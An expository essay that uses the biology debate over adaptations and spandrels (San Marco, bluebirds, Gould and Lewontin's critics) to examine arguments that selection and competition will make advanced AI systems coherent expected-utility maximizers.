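# Spandrels and the Adaptationism Critique of AI Coherence Arguments

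## What are adaptations, spandrels and coherent agents?

In evolutionary biology, an adaptation is a trait that exists because it helped its bearers succeed in a process of selection. A spandrel, or by-product, is a trait that exists as a side effect of something else, even if it later proves useful. In decision theory, the study of how agents choose, an agent is coherent when its preferences and beliefs fit the axioms of expected utility theory. An observer can then describe it as always taking the option with the highest probability-weighted value. Some researchers expect competition and training to make advanced AI systems coherent. That is a forecast about what selection produces, and biologists have disagreed about such forecasts since the nineteenth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism*.

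### How selection works

In an example from Darwin, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, the wolves in a population differ in leg length. Long-legged wolves run faster, catch more prey and starve less often, so they leave more pups. Because pups tend to resemble their parents, the next generation has longer legs on average. If this continues for enough generations, a trait that began in a few animals spreads through the whole population.

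In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced the argument to three principles. Individuals differ; different variants survive and reproduce at different rates; and fitness is heritable, meaning that parents who contribute a lot to later generations tend to have offspring who do too. These principles are usually shortened to variation, differential success and inheritance.

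Lewontin concluded that any entities with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve. They don't have to be genes or organisms, and the inheritance could be cultural. Nor do they have to compete for anything scarce. Two strains of bacteria in a surplus of broth undergo selection if one divides faster. His most striking example is a test tube of RNA molecules and a copying enzyme, from experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues. When the mixture contained a chemical that interferes with copying, a resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the ordinary molecule every 4.1. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so selection favored neither. The mutant's advantage depended on the mixture it was in.

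For a trait to spread, the parents that have more offspring also have to be the ones that pass it on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example from the philosopher Samir Okasha, who imagines a population in which some parents with a trait have many offspring that do not closely resemble them, while other parents with the same trait have few offspring, but those offspring closely resemble them. On average, parents with the trait have more offspring and offspring resemble their parents, but the trait may still not spread.

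### Adaptations and by-products

Calling a trait an adaptation makes a claim about its history. The trait's current usefulness is not enough to support that claim, because useful traits can arise for other reasons. The biologist George C. Williams therefore called adaptation "a special and onerous concept", as quoted in *The Elephant and the Spandrel*. He wanted biologists to use it only where they could show that selection had produced the trait.

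The standard illustration of the alternative comes from St Mark's in Venice (San Marco), where the central dome rests on four rounded arches. Where two arches meet at right angles, they leave a tapering triangular space between them, making four spaces in all. Mosaicists later filled each one with an evangelist in the upper part and, below him, a man representing one of four biblical rivers, who pours water from a pitcher into the narrowing space beneath his feet. The pictures fit so well that a visitor might suppose the triangles were made to hold them. In fact, the triangles were a by-product of the arches, and the mosaicists made good use of them. Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, used the example to warn biologists against the same kind of inference. The triangles also influenced the art above them. The dome is radially symmetrical,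 but its mosaics are arranged in quadrants, one for each triangle.

Gould and Lewontin's second example is King's College Chapel in Cambridge. A fan-vaulted ceiling must have a row of open spaces along its midline, and the ones at King's hold bosses carved alternately with the Tudor rose and the portcullis. Nobody thinks the vault exists to display the bosses, but Gould and Lewontin suspected that biologists would think something very similar about an organism built the same way. The next section covers their detailed objections to the biology of their day.

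Some critics of the example pointed out that architects call these spaces pendentives, and others argued that the spaces are adaptations after all. The second objection has some force, because the triangles help to hold up the structure above them. Gould (1997), in *The exaptive excellence of spandrels as a term and prototype*, replied that he and Lewontin had meant the number of the spaces, four, and their roughly triangular shape, both of which follow inevitably from the design. That seems a fair answer, though it narrows the claim. The same piece of masonry can be functional in one respect and a by-product in another, so it matters which property one is trying to explain.

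By-products can be large and useful, too. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) describes a mathematical model in which simulated females divide their energy between brain, reproductive tissue and the rest of the body. Survival is constant and fertility depends only on the number of mature ovarian follicles, so brain size has no direct effect on reproductive success. Brain size still evolves from that of australopiths, early relatives of humans with brains slightly larger than a chimpanzee's, to that of *Homo sapiens*. This happens because, under a hard ecology and what looks like cumulative culture, the mutations that raise the follicle count also tend to enlarge the brain. The larger brains are useful because they hold the skills the females use to get energy from their surroundings.

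The model undercuts the intuition that a complex, useful organ that uses a lot of energy could not be a by-product. It does not settle how real brains evolved, because it assumes no direct selection on brains, and González-Forero and Gómez-Robles call the answer relatively uncertain. The model also shows how the meaning of "adaptation" can shift. Skills bring in energy and energy supports follicles, so a biologist who counts indirect help might call the simulated brain an adaptation. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles resist this because slightly smaller brains would have raised fitness by the end of the simulation.

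### Preferences, credences and utilities

Decision theory starts from an agent that has to choose between options whose results are uncertain. Its preferences say which options it would choose over which others. Its credences are its degrees of belief, written as probabilities, and its utilities are numbers for how desirable it finds each outcome. The expected utility of an act *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σₛ Cr(*s*) × U(*s*, *a*)

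where *s* runs over the possible states of the world, Cr(*s*) is the agent's credence that *s* is the actual state, and U(*s*, *a*) is the utility of what happens if the agent does *a* in that state.

The philosopher Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, illustrates expected utility with a bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. If each pound is worth one unit of utility, the bet has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3. Refusing it is worth 0, so the agent should accept. If the £4 is the agent's bus fare home, and losing it has a utility of −12, the expected utility becomes 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−12) = −1, and the agent should refuse. Expected utility theory allows either set of utilities and specifies only how the agent should combine them with its beliefs.

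Why should anyone combine them in this way? The usual answer goes through four axioms, which are conditions on preferences. Bales states them for "prospects", meaning probability distributions over outcomes:

- Completeness: for any two prospects, the agent prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then it ranks A at least as high as C.
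- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and will keep B when the chance of C is high enough.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it still prefers A to B when each comes with the same chance of getting some third prospect C instead.

Independence looks harmless, but it is the axiom people most famously violate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, gives a simplified version of the evidence in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Offered either $1 million for certain or a 90% chance of $5 million, most people take the certain million. Offered either a 50% chance of $1 million or a 45% chance of $5 million, most choose the 45% chance. But the second pair is the first pair played only if a coin lands heads. Set the utility of getting nothing at 0. The first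 choice then requires U($1m) > 0.9 × U($5m), the second requires 0.45 × U($5m) > 0.5 × U($1m), and doubling the second inequality gives 0.9 × U($5m) > U($1m). No assignment of utilities satisfies both. This pattern is called the Allais paradox.

A representation theorem shows that if an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, the agent always chooses as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. In the version Bales uses, the credences are already built into the prospects, while other versions derive them along with the utilities. The utility numbers are partly a matter of convention, because doubling every utility or adding a million to each leaves every choice the same. The theorem does not establish that any actual agent satisfies the axioms, or what a coherent agent will want.

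### The traveller who pays to go in a circle

The theorem gives an agent a reason to obey the axioms only if breaking them would leave it worse off. The best-known example is a series of taxi rides around San Francisco Bay, described in *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital. A traveller in Berkeley would rather be in San Francisco and pays $50 for the ride. Once there, she would rather be in San Jose and pays another $50. In San Jose, she would rather be in Berkeley and pays $50 more. She is back where she started with the same preferences, but $150 poorer.

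Her preferences violate transitivity. She ranks San Jose above San Francisco and San Francisco above Berkeley, which requires her to rank San Jose above Berkeley, but she ranks Berkeley above San Jose. No utilities fit these preferences, since Berkeley would need a higher number than San Jose, San Jose a higher one than San Francisco, and San Francisco a higher one than Berkeley. Staying at home would have left her in the same city with $150 more. Her round trip is therefore a dominated strategy, meaning that it is worse than an available alternative in some respect she cares about and better in none. A money pump is a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it with a sure loss. An agent is exploitable, as the term is used here, when the structure of its own preferences opens it to a money pump. This doesn't include being lied to or robbed, which can also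 happen to coherent agents.

The traveller in this example loses money on taxis without anyone exploiting her. Arbital credits the argument to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who used Memphis, New York and Chicago as the cities in a 2008 talk. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, observed that an agent with circular preferences can waste its resources on its own, and that other agents can also discover the circle and profit from it. The example assumes that the traveller has a steady preference for money, or for something money buys. Without that preference, there is no common measure by which she ends up worse off. The example doesn't determine which city she should prefer, because any of the six ways to rank three cities without ties would have saved her the fare.

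The people in the Allais paradox can lose money in a similar way. Yudkowsky imagines a coin flip that decides whether the player gets to play, and a switch that selects which option they play. The switch starts at the $1 million option. Before the flip, the player pays a penny to move it to the $5 million option. If the coin allows play, the choice is now between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, so the player pays a second penny to move the switch back. The player would have saved money by leaving the switch alone, whichever way the coin landed.

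Continuity is the only one of the representation theorem's four required axioms that the money pumps do not cover. Bales considers an agent that will not accept any risk of C, however small, to get A instead of B. It will pay a penny to remove a risk of C, whether that risk is 10%, 0.01% or smaller still. The agent suffers no guaranteed loss, because the penny buys a lower chance of C, though the trade may look foolish.

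### Calculating and acting as if

The claim that an agent maximizes expected utility has two readings. On the stronger reading, the agent stores credences and utilities, which it multiplies, adds up and compares before it acts. On the weaker reading, the agent only makes the choices it would make if it did all that. Bales works with the weaker reading, because the agent's inner workings make no difference to predicting its behaviour, and because a representation theorem supports only that reading.

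Yudkowsky illustrates the gap with Robert, a hospital administrator who has $100 million to spend and wants only to save as many lives as possible. He can fund a liver transplant that saves one child for $1 million, a dialysis machine that saves three people for $100,000, or hygiene training for nurses that saves an expected hundred people for $10,000. If Robert pays for the transplant and turns down the other two, he has made a mistake by his own standard, because the same million would have bought both, saved an expected 103 lives and left $890,000 over. If he avoids all such mistakes, his decisions will look as though he had put a consistent price on a life, setting aside projects too large for his budget. For example, he may accept everything that costs less than $500,000 per life and reject everything above $600,000, which would fit a price of $510,000 as well as one of $590,000. Robert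 himself may find the idea of pricing a life abhorrent and never think of a number, because he just moves money around until he cannot see how to save anyone else.

The weaker reading, however, can become too easy to satisfy. Katja Grace, drawing on the AI researcher Rohin Shah, argues in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent might have a utility function that ranks that history above every other. The traveller might enjoy taxis. To call her incoherent, an observer has to assume that she cares about where she is and how much money she has, and not about the ride. We therefore learn something from calling an agent coherent only once we have settled which outcomes count as different for it.

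Coherence in this behavioural sense is a pattern in what an agent does, and we can ask how it arose, as we can with the triangles under the dome. Proponents of the coherence argument predict that selection will produce coherence in advanced AI systems, because incoherent choices waste resources and wasteful systems lose out. The critique that began with San Marco concerns whether selection justifies that prediction.

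## What did Gould and Lewontin object to, and how were they answered?

In 1979 Gould, a palaeontologist, and Lewontin, a population geneticist, criticised a way of working that they called the adaptationist programme. They also called it the Panglossian paradigm, after Dr Pangloss, the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who believes that noses exist to carry spectacles. The dispute was already decades old. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ronald Fisher had argued in 1930 that natural selection is the only important influence on how traits evolve, while Sewall Wright gave other causes more weight. By the 1970s, many biologists were explaining behaviour as the best available strategy for survival and reproduction, and sociobiologists, who study the evolution of social behaviour, had begun to explain human behaviour the same way.

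### Two steps and four habits

Gould and Lewontin say that an adaptationist divides the organism into traits, then explains each one as the best possible structure for its function. The division itself can be wrong. Their favorite example is the human chin, which looks like a separate thing but is the product of two growth fields in the jaw. A biologist who treats the chin as a trait in its own right arrives at an account of its origin opposite to the one specialists generally favored at the time.

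When a part is worse than it could be, the adaptationist appeals to trade-offs, arguing that improving it would do too much harm elsewhere and that the organism as a whole is still the best compromise available. Pangloss reasons this way about his syphilis, which he says came from Columbus's voyage to the West Indies, without which Europe would have no chocolate. This reasoning can turn any imperfection into further evidence of good design, and the biologist never considers that a part might be poor for reasons unrelated to selection.

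Gould and Lewontin expected their colleagues to protest that they already accepted other causes of evolution, such as genetic drift, the random change in how common each variant of a gene is. They replied that biologists accepted these causes in principle and then confined them to cases too rare to matter. They listed four habits of argument that kept the search for adaptations going:

- If one adaptive explanation fails, try another. Biologists once thought that the zigzag edges of some shells strengthened them, and later that the edges worked as sieves.
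- If no other explanation is at hand, assume that one exists. Costa and Bisol looked for a link between genetic variation in deep-sea animals and the stability of their environment. They found none, and suggested that different groups of animals must have different adaptive strategies.
- Blame ignorance of how the animal lives. Alfred Russel Wallace argued in 1899 that every detail of a land snail's colour and form must be useful, because differences too slight for us to notice might matter greatly to a snail.
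- Concentrate on present use. A museum label in Boston called the tiny front legs of *Tyrannosaurus* a puzzle and suggested that they helped the animal to stand up.

Gould and Lewontin didn't doubt that the dinosaur used its front legs for something. But its ancestors had longer ones, so the question is why the legs shrank. The shrinkage may have been a developmental side effect of a larger head and hind legs, which biologists can test by measuring how body parts scale with one another.

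Gould and Lewontin were mainly concerned with how biologists tested adaptive explanations. They wrote that they would have objected much less if a failed test could lead a biologist to abandon the adaptive approach to a trait. Instead, when one adaptive story failed, biologists replaced it with another, and many accepted a story once it was plausible and consistent with natural selection. Plausible stories are easy to find, so this standard excludes very little.

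### The bluebirds

Their most detailed example is a 1976 study of mountain bluebirds by David Barash. While the male of a pair was away foraging, Barash placed a stuffed male near the nest, then counted the returning male's aggressive approaches to the model and to his mate. He did this three times at each of two nests, at ten-day intervals, once before the female laid her eggs and twice afterwards. In the first trial, the males were very aggressive toward the model and less so, though still substantially, toward their mates. Aggression toward the model fell steadily over the later trials, and aggression toward the mates fell almost to zero.

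Barash explained the pattern by paternity. Before the female lays her eggs, a strange male near the nest may father the chicks, so the resident male benefits from attacking him. He may also benefit from driving off a mate who seems unfaithful, if other females are available. Once she has laid, the stranger can no longer father those chicks. Barash concluded that his results were consistent with evolutionary theory and did not take the question further.

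Gould and Lewontin pointed out a much simpler possibility, that the male may have recognized the stuffed bird as a fake by the second trial because he had seen it before. Every trial after laying was also a repeat trial, so Barash's counts could not separate the two explanations. He could have tested them by showing the model to some males for the first time after laying. Those males should have stayed fairly calm if paternity mattered, but attacked if familiarity did.

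After this criticism, Morton and colleagues repeated the study with eastern bluebirds, a closely related species, and added a stuffed female. They had hoped to confirm Barash's result, but no male attacked his mate after inspecting the model at any stage of nesting. The females attacked the stuffed female more than the males attacked the stuffed male.

Morton and colleagues still did not question Barash's explanation. They suggested that spare females might be scarce among eastern bluebirds and plentiful among mountain bluebirds, so that only a male mountain bluebird can be suspicious of his mate without much risk of ending up without one. They added that both studies were consistent with evolutionary theory, as any careful study presumably would be. Gould and Lewontin asked what good a theory is if it cannot fail in careful study.

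The case is a little weaker than Gould and Lewontin made it sound. A negative result in one species doesn't show that Barash was wrong about another, and someone could test the suggestion about spare females by counting unmated birds in both. But Morton and colleagues offered that suggestion only as a conjecture, and Barash's result came from two nests and an experiment that could not rule out familiarity as the explanation.

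### Five alternatives to direct adaptation

Gould and Lewontin gave five kinds of possible explanation for the origin of a trait that is not a direct adaptation, and they called their list incomplete.

Chance alone can establish a trait. Populations are finite, so gene variants become more or less common by luck, especially when a few immigrants start a new population. Two isolated populations can end up with different variants even though neither variant is better.

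Chance also interferes with selection. Most new mutations disappear almost at once, because their first few carriers may die young or leave no offspring for reasons unrelated to the mutation. If each copy of a favorable mutation leaves 1 + *s* copies in the next generation on average, while each copy of the ordinary gene leaves 1, the probability that the mutation spreads through the whole population is only about 2*s*.

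A short calculation gives this figure for a large population. Let *p* be the probability that the line descending from one copy survives. If the number of copies it leaves follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of independent rare events) with mean 1 + *s*, the line dies out with probability

1 − *p* = e^(−(1+*s*)*p*) ≈ 1 − (1 + *s*)*p* + *p*²/2

when *s* and *p* are small. Cancelling terms leaves *sp* ≈ *p*²/2, so *p* ≈ 2*s*. A mutation with a 1% advantage therefore has about a 2% chance of taking hold, and would have to arise about fifty times, on average, before it did. With an advantage of one in 2,000, the chance falls to one in 1,000. Gould and Lewontin concluded that a biologist can't assume that the right mutation will spread eventually, because "eventually" may be a very long time.

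Drift can even establish the worse of two variants. How often this happens depends on the population size *N* multiplied by the better variant's advantage *s*. The worse variant rarely takes over when *Ns* is large, but it often does when *Ns* is about 1 or less. Selection for a 1% advantage is therefore unreliable in a population of 100 but dependable in a population of a million. Selection can be unreliable even in large populations when many genes influence a trait, such as body shape or behaviour, because each gene may contribute only a tiny part of the benefit. For a gene with an advantage of one in a million, *Ns* is only 1 in a population of a million animals.

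A part may also change because selection acts on something else that development or genetics ties to it. Biologists call this a correlated response. When Falconer selected mice for body size alone, their brains changed too. Russell Lande calculated that brain size rose as roughly the 0.35 power of body size, so a mouse twice as large would have a brain about 27% larger. Biologists find similar exponents, between 0.2 and 0.4, when they compare adults of different sizes within one warm-blooded species. Gould had once proposed an adaptive explanation for these exponents, but he and Lewontin now thought the exponents probably needed none. Certain mites, flies and beetles that feed on short-lived patches of fungus are another example. The females reproduce while they are still larvae, and their young eat them from the inside. Selection favored rapid generations, and the mothers' juvenile form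 was a by-product.

Selection can also spread a trait that doesn't improve an organism's design. Lewontin imagined a mutation that doubles the number of eggs an animal lays without helping it use food more efficiently. The mutation spreads throughout the population, but the extra young starve and the animals are no better off. If the extra young attract a predator, the population may even shrink. Good design can also appear without selection for it. Sponges and corals are often well shaped for the currents around them, but much of this fit comes from the current shaping them as they grow, since genetically identical members of a colony take different forms in different spots. Gould and Lewontin used "adaptation" here for any good fit between an organism and its surroundings, including fit that comes from learning from others or from an individual's adjustment during its own life, as when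 people get used to high altitude. On the historical definition, the coral's shape is not an adaptation, although its capacity to grow to suit the current may be one.

Several adaptations may solve the same problem equally well. On rocky, windy coasts in the Bahamas, the land snail *Cerion* almost always has a white, thick, squat shell, and selection explains why. The snails have two developmental routes to whiteness, two to thickness and three to squatness, and all twelve combinations occur. Gould and Lewontin saw no point in asking which combination is the best design, because the one found on a given island is probably an accident of history.

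San Marco illustrates the remaining alternative, in which a part exists for reasons of architecture, development or history and the organism then makes use of it. The biological example is a chevron pattern that the palaeontologist Adolf Seilacher traced through all groups of molluscs, where it appears as ribs, grooves, colours and mineral deposits. In most species it seems to do nothing. Some of the clams with coloured chevrons live buried in sediment, where the colours are invisible. But in the clam *Corculum cardissa*, the pattern forms translucent triangles in an otherwise opaque shell, and algae that live inside the clam grow beneath them. A biologist who knew only that species could easily conclude that the pattern evolved to let in light. Seilacher also noticed that the pattern varies a great deal where it appears useless and much less where it has a function, which gives biologists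 one way to tell whether it has a function in a given species.

### What the critics granted

Gould and Lewontin agreed with Darwin that natural selection is the most important mechanism of evolution, and quoted his complaint that people kept misreporting him as saying it was the only one. Some biologists in continental Europe held that an unknown internal mechanism builds the basic body plans of animals, and Gould and Lewontin dismissed this as close to mysticism. They thought instead that an organism develops as an integrated whole, so development and history sharply limit which changes are possible, even where selection decides among them.

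They also accepted particular adaptations. Across the major groups of vertebrates, brain size rises as about the 0.66 power of body size, and they had no doubt that this regularity reflects selection, though they didn't know what it was for. A year earlier, Lewontin (1978) had written in *Adaptation* that organisms fit their surroundings remarkably well and look as though someone had carefully designed them. Gould later said in *The Pattern of Life's History* that the spandrels paper was never meant to "trash" natural selection, "which obviously happens". He objected to the idea that natural selection is responsible for everything about organisms' form.

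### The biologists reply

John Maynard Smith had begun to answer Lewontin before the 1979 paper appeared, in a 1978 review that started from two of Lewontin's articles. Maynard Smith was a leading user of optimality models, in which a biologist lists the forms a trait could take, chooses a measure of success and works out which form scores highest. He disagreed with parts of the articles but urged his colleagues to take the criticisms seriously. He thought the most damaging criticism was that such models are hard to test.

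Maynard Smith also denied that the method requires nature to optimize, as the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2001) reports in *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*. He did accept that the method would be useless if organisms were not well adapted. He answered that the models already included constraints, because a modeller has to decide which forms are possible before comparing them, and that decision is a statement about what development allows. Godfrey-Smith and Jon Wilkins (2006) report this reply in a handbook chapter and add that he admitted biologists may have paid too little attention to how they draw up the list of possible forms.

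Geoffrey Parker and Maynard Smith (1990) defended the same approach in *Optimality theory in evolutionary biology*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites them for the argument that genetic constraints do not last, because new mutations eventually remove them. For instance, if a gene improves one trait but damages another, a later mutation may suppress the damage. That requires the right mutation to arise in time and the environment to stay stable while it spreads, and how often both happen is an empirical question.

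When an optimality model's prediction fails, biologists in this tradition reject that model and build another, with different assumptions about what is possible or what increases fitness. They test their assumptions about the trait and take selection as given. This is good science when the rival models predict different things, though it can look like the habit of replacing one failed story with another. Maynard Smith's example was a study by Clutton-Brock and Harvey of why male and female primates differ in size. They compared two explanations, competition among males and a difference in the resources that the sexes use, and the evidence favored competition. Both explanations were adaptive, however, so the comparison could not have shown that the size difference was a by-product.

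Ernst Mayr, one of the most senior evolutionary biologists of the time, defended the habit in *How to Carry Out the Adaptationist Program?* (1983). He pointed out that scientists in every field try another hypothesis when one fails. Researchers studying how birds find their way home, for example, tested the sun, the stars, magnetism and smell in turn. Mayr also thought that evolutionary biologists had a special reason to try selection first. They can probably never prove that a trait arose by chance, but they can make a selective explanation probable by showing that selection would favor the trait. He therefore argued that they should attribute a trait to chance only tentatively, and only after every attempt at a selective explanation has failed.

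That rule seems to credit selection too readily. Showing that selection would favor a trait now does not show that selection produced it. The rule also treats chance as the only alternative, although many by-products do not arise by chance. The mouse brains, for example, grew because of selection on bodies, and an experiment could show it. Mayr also claimed that all of Gould and Lewontin's alternatives ultimately rest on natural selection. This is wrong about drift, the first alternative on their list.

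Mayr also argued that looking for functions has worked. Asking why veins have valves helped William Harvey discover the circulation of the blood, and Mayr doubted that anyone would know what the thymus or the spleen does if biologists had not kept asking such questions. This is good evidence that asking what a part does leads to discoveries, but weaker evidence about origins, since Harvey worked in the seventeenth century and needed no theory of how the valves had evolved. Mayr had better evidence about origins. Unrelated fleas that live on the same kind of host often have similar bristles, so a specialist can infer something correct about the host's hair from a new species of flea. Since these fleas are unrelated, the similarity would not come from shared ancestry, but adaptation to the host would produce it.

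Mayr called the attack on unsupported adaptive explanations fully justified, agreed that it would be absurd to seek a separate adaptation in every small part of an organism, and accepted that mammal embryos keep gill arches only because later development depends on them. But he thought the worst offenders had written generations earlier and that few of his contemporaries worked the way Gould and Lewontin described.

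The sharpest reply was a parody, David Queller's *The Spaniels of St. Marx and the Panglossian Paradox* (1995), which imitated the puns and literary allusions of the 1979 paper to show that such writing can mislead. Queller, who studied social insects, argued that what Gould and Lewontin called stories were hypotheses, which scientists have to think of before they can test them. Biologists gained powerful new ideas about social behaviour in the 1960s and rushed to apply them, and careful testing took longer. He granted that the charge was partly true, because some of that work had paid little attention to evidence.

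Queller also argued that Gould and Lewontin were wrong to cast Pangloss as an adaptationist. Pangloss never claims that syphilis is good for anything. He treats it as a side effect of the voyage that brought chocolate, which resembles their account of correlated parts. Queller has a point, since the same facts can be described as a trade-off or a by-product. But Pangloss also claims that the whole package is the best one possible, and that makes him an adaptationist.

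To show that adaptive explanations had held up, Queller cited a study by Winsor of how later papers used the 1979 article. Many of those papers mentioned its alternatives, explained why they did not fit the case at hand, and settled on an adaptation. The alternatives may have failed fair tests, or biologists may have acknowledged them and then set them aside, as Gould and Lewontin complained. Citations alone can't show which. Queller also described the 1979 paper as part of a political attack on sociobiology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects that reading as historically incorrect because the dispute is much older.

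Godfrey-Smith and Wilkins judge that neither side won. Most evolutionary biologists still give selection a privileged place in their explanations, but they have accepted much of the criticism. They now routinely map changes in a trait onto a family tree of species and test DNA statistically for signs of selection, rather than taking selection for granted. The improvement is uneven, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticizes biologists who still publish claims that a trait is optimal without naming a single alternative.

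### Three kinds of adaptationism, or one?

Part of the reason the two sides talked past each other is that "adaptationism" can mean several things. Godfrey-Smith separates three:

- Empirical adaptationism is the claim that selection is powerful and everywhere, and that few constraints limit the variation it works on. To a large degree, biologists can predict how a trait will evolve from selection alone.
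- Explanatory adaptationism is the claim that the apparent design of organisms is the most important thing for biology to explain, and that selection explains it.
- Methodological adaptationism is advice to researchers that the best way to study an organism is to look for adaptation and good design.

Someone can hold any one of these views without the others. Richard Dawkins, for example, believes that apparent design is the central problem of biology and that only selection solves it. Yet he is untroubled by Motoo Kimura's neutral theory, which attributes most molecular genetic variation to mutation and drift. Even if selection explained only 1% of molecular change, Dawkins would consider that the 1% that matters. George C. Williams, who called adaptation an "onerous" concept, may have combined a strong belief in selection with the opposite advice about method.

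The three also need different kinds of support. Biologists can test empirical adaptationism by comparing how well models fit the data with and without causes other than selection, or by checking whether unrelated species in similar surroundings evolve to resemble each other. Support for methodological adaptationism comes either from empirical adaptationism or from a record of success like the one Mayr described. Godfrey-Smith doubts that biological evidence can settle explanatory adaptationism, because that claim depends on which questions people find important. Gould and Lewontin attacked the empirical and methodological kinds, so replying that only selection can explain the eye does not answer their objection. Of the three, only empirical adaptationism is a claim about what selection will produce, and a prediction about AI systems would need something like it.

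The philosopher Rose Novick recently argued in *One Kind of Adaptationism* that this independence is superficial. Novick accepts that none of the three claims logically implies another, but holds that arguments for the empirical and methodological kinds always rely on the explanatory kind. Novick uses an example from Tim Lewens to help show why. An animal runs on its hind legs and never uses its forelimbs. Long hind legs make it faster and long forelimbs get in its way, but its development allows only four long limbs or four short ones. Selection leaves it with four long limbs. A model that compares the two available bodies predicts this correctly, but it cannot explain why the animal has long forelimbs instead of short ones, because long hind legs with short forelimbs were never an option.

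Novick thinks the adaptationist has two choices. One is to claim only that selection explains which of the available bodies won. A biologist who thinks development matters more than selection can agree with that, so Novick does not count it as adaptationism. The other is to say that the question that matters is which available body won, and this is explanatory adaptationism. The case for an adaptationist method also depends on a claim about what matters. Looking for adaptations first may be a good way to find them, but it is the best way to begin studying evolution only if adaptations are what biologists most need to find. Novick adds that explanatory adaptationism is indefensible, so the other kinds are too.

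Much of this depends on the definition of adaptationism. Novick doesn't count a claim as adaptationist if opponents of adaptationism could accept it, and admits that this argument has the form of a "No True Scotsman", in which the speaker protects a generalization by disqualifying the exceptions. Whatever we call it, the modest empirical claim still stands, and in many cases biologists may be able to predict which of the available variants will win. To predict what will evolve, they also have to know which variants will be available, and for the imaginary runner that depends on how its limbs develop.

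## Why would competition make AI systems coherent?

The coherence argument is a prediction of this kind about machines, though its proponents do not claim to know how future AI systems will work.

### Designers and rivals

The usual defence of expected utility theory starts from axioms that a rational agent supposedly has to accept. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, thought this a poor basis for predicting AI, because it is hard to argue that a system with a complicated history will obey a particular list of axioms. Omohundro instead asked what a system would lose by breaking them. Everything a system does uses space, time, matter or energy, and a system that breaks the axioms can waste these resources by its own standards. Omohundro called such a weakness a vulnerability and argued that a system with no vulnerabilities must behave as an expected-utility maximizer.

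One pressure to remove vulnerabilities comes from the people who build the systems. Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational*, used the example of Iron Dome, Israel's missile defence system. Each interception takes two $50,000 missiles, while the incoming rocket may have cost a few hundred dollars and be heading for an empty field. The control system therefore has to weigh the expected harm from each rocket against the $100,000 cost of stopping it. Suppose it fires at a rocket with a 1% chance of doing $1 million of damage and ignores another with a 50% chance of doing the same. The expected damage is $10,000 from the first rocket and $500,000 from the second, so firing at the second instead would have prevented fifty times as much. Designers who noticed this mistake would correct it, and they have strong reasons to look for such mistakes when lives are at stake.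 Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, added that military and economic pressures were driving the rapid development of autonomous systems.

Rivals also create pressure toward coherence. In the 2008 talk, Omohundro compared an adversary who looks for someone's irrational bets to a species that exploits another species' irrational behaviour. In both cases the victim loses resources, and in the biological case natural selection then tends to remove the behaviour. But this pressure affects only the weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting.

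Neither pressure could make a system perfectly coherent, because that would take too much computing. If a system can receive *S* different inputs and take *A* different actions at each of *N* steps, a straightforward search for the best action takes on the order of *N* × *S*ᴺ × *A*ᴺ operations. With ten inputs, ten actions and ten steps, that is 10²¹ operations, which would take more than 30,000 years on a computer that performs a billion a second. Omohundro therefore expected systems to approximate full rationality as closely as their computing resources allowed. The best design for a very limited system is a set of fixed responses. As resources grow, the best design includes learning, deliberation and eventually self-improvement.

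### The premises

Later writers made the argument more general. Put together from Omohundro, Yudkowsky, Arbital and Bales, its strongest form runs as follows:

1. An agent whose preferences violate completeness, transitivity or independence will follow a dominated strategy in some situations.
2. Advanced AI systems will meet some of those situations, and the losses will count against them by the standards that their developers, customers or rivals apply.
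3. Strong and general optimization will shape these systems.
4. Such optimization removes dominated behaviour when a better alternative is easy to find and cheap to compute.
5. If humans can predict a particular incoherence in an advanced system, a better alternative is easy to find and cheap to compute.

Humans should therefore not expect to predict any particular incoherence in an advanced AI system, and should reason about the system as if it maximized expected utility. The first premise omits continuity because no money pump argument supports it. Bales suggests that a forecaster could add continuity as a simplifying assumption.

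Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* gives an example of a dominated strategy that an observer can recognize while knowing very little about the agent's preferences. Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends with five apples and one orange, so the trades have lost her three apples. As long as she likes apples at all, we can see that she has done badly without knowing how much she likes oranges.

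The fourth premise is Arbital's main contribution. A programmer who sees an AI system spend $150 on a circular taxi ride will want to stop it, and a training process that rewards the system for having money left will also tend to discourage the trip. Neither correction requires anyone to be looking for irrationality or to have heard of the theorems. Each one deals with a single visible loss, but according to Arbital, enough of them should leave a system that looks coherent.

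The fifth premise deals with limited computing power. Suppose someone asks an AI system how likely a mathematical statement is to be true, and it answers 40%. Asked for the probability that the statement and a certain lemma are both true, it answers 60%, because thinking about the lemma has helped it see a proof. These answers are inconsistent, since two claims together can't be more probable than either one alone. Arbital accepts that even an advanced agent may do this, because no agent with limited computing power can work out all the consequences of its beliefs. It claims only that humans won't be able to predict any large incoherence. The system should also be able to foresee any error simple enough for us to foresee, and an error big enough for us to care about should be worth removing.

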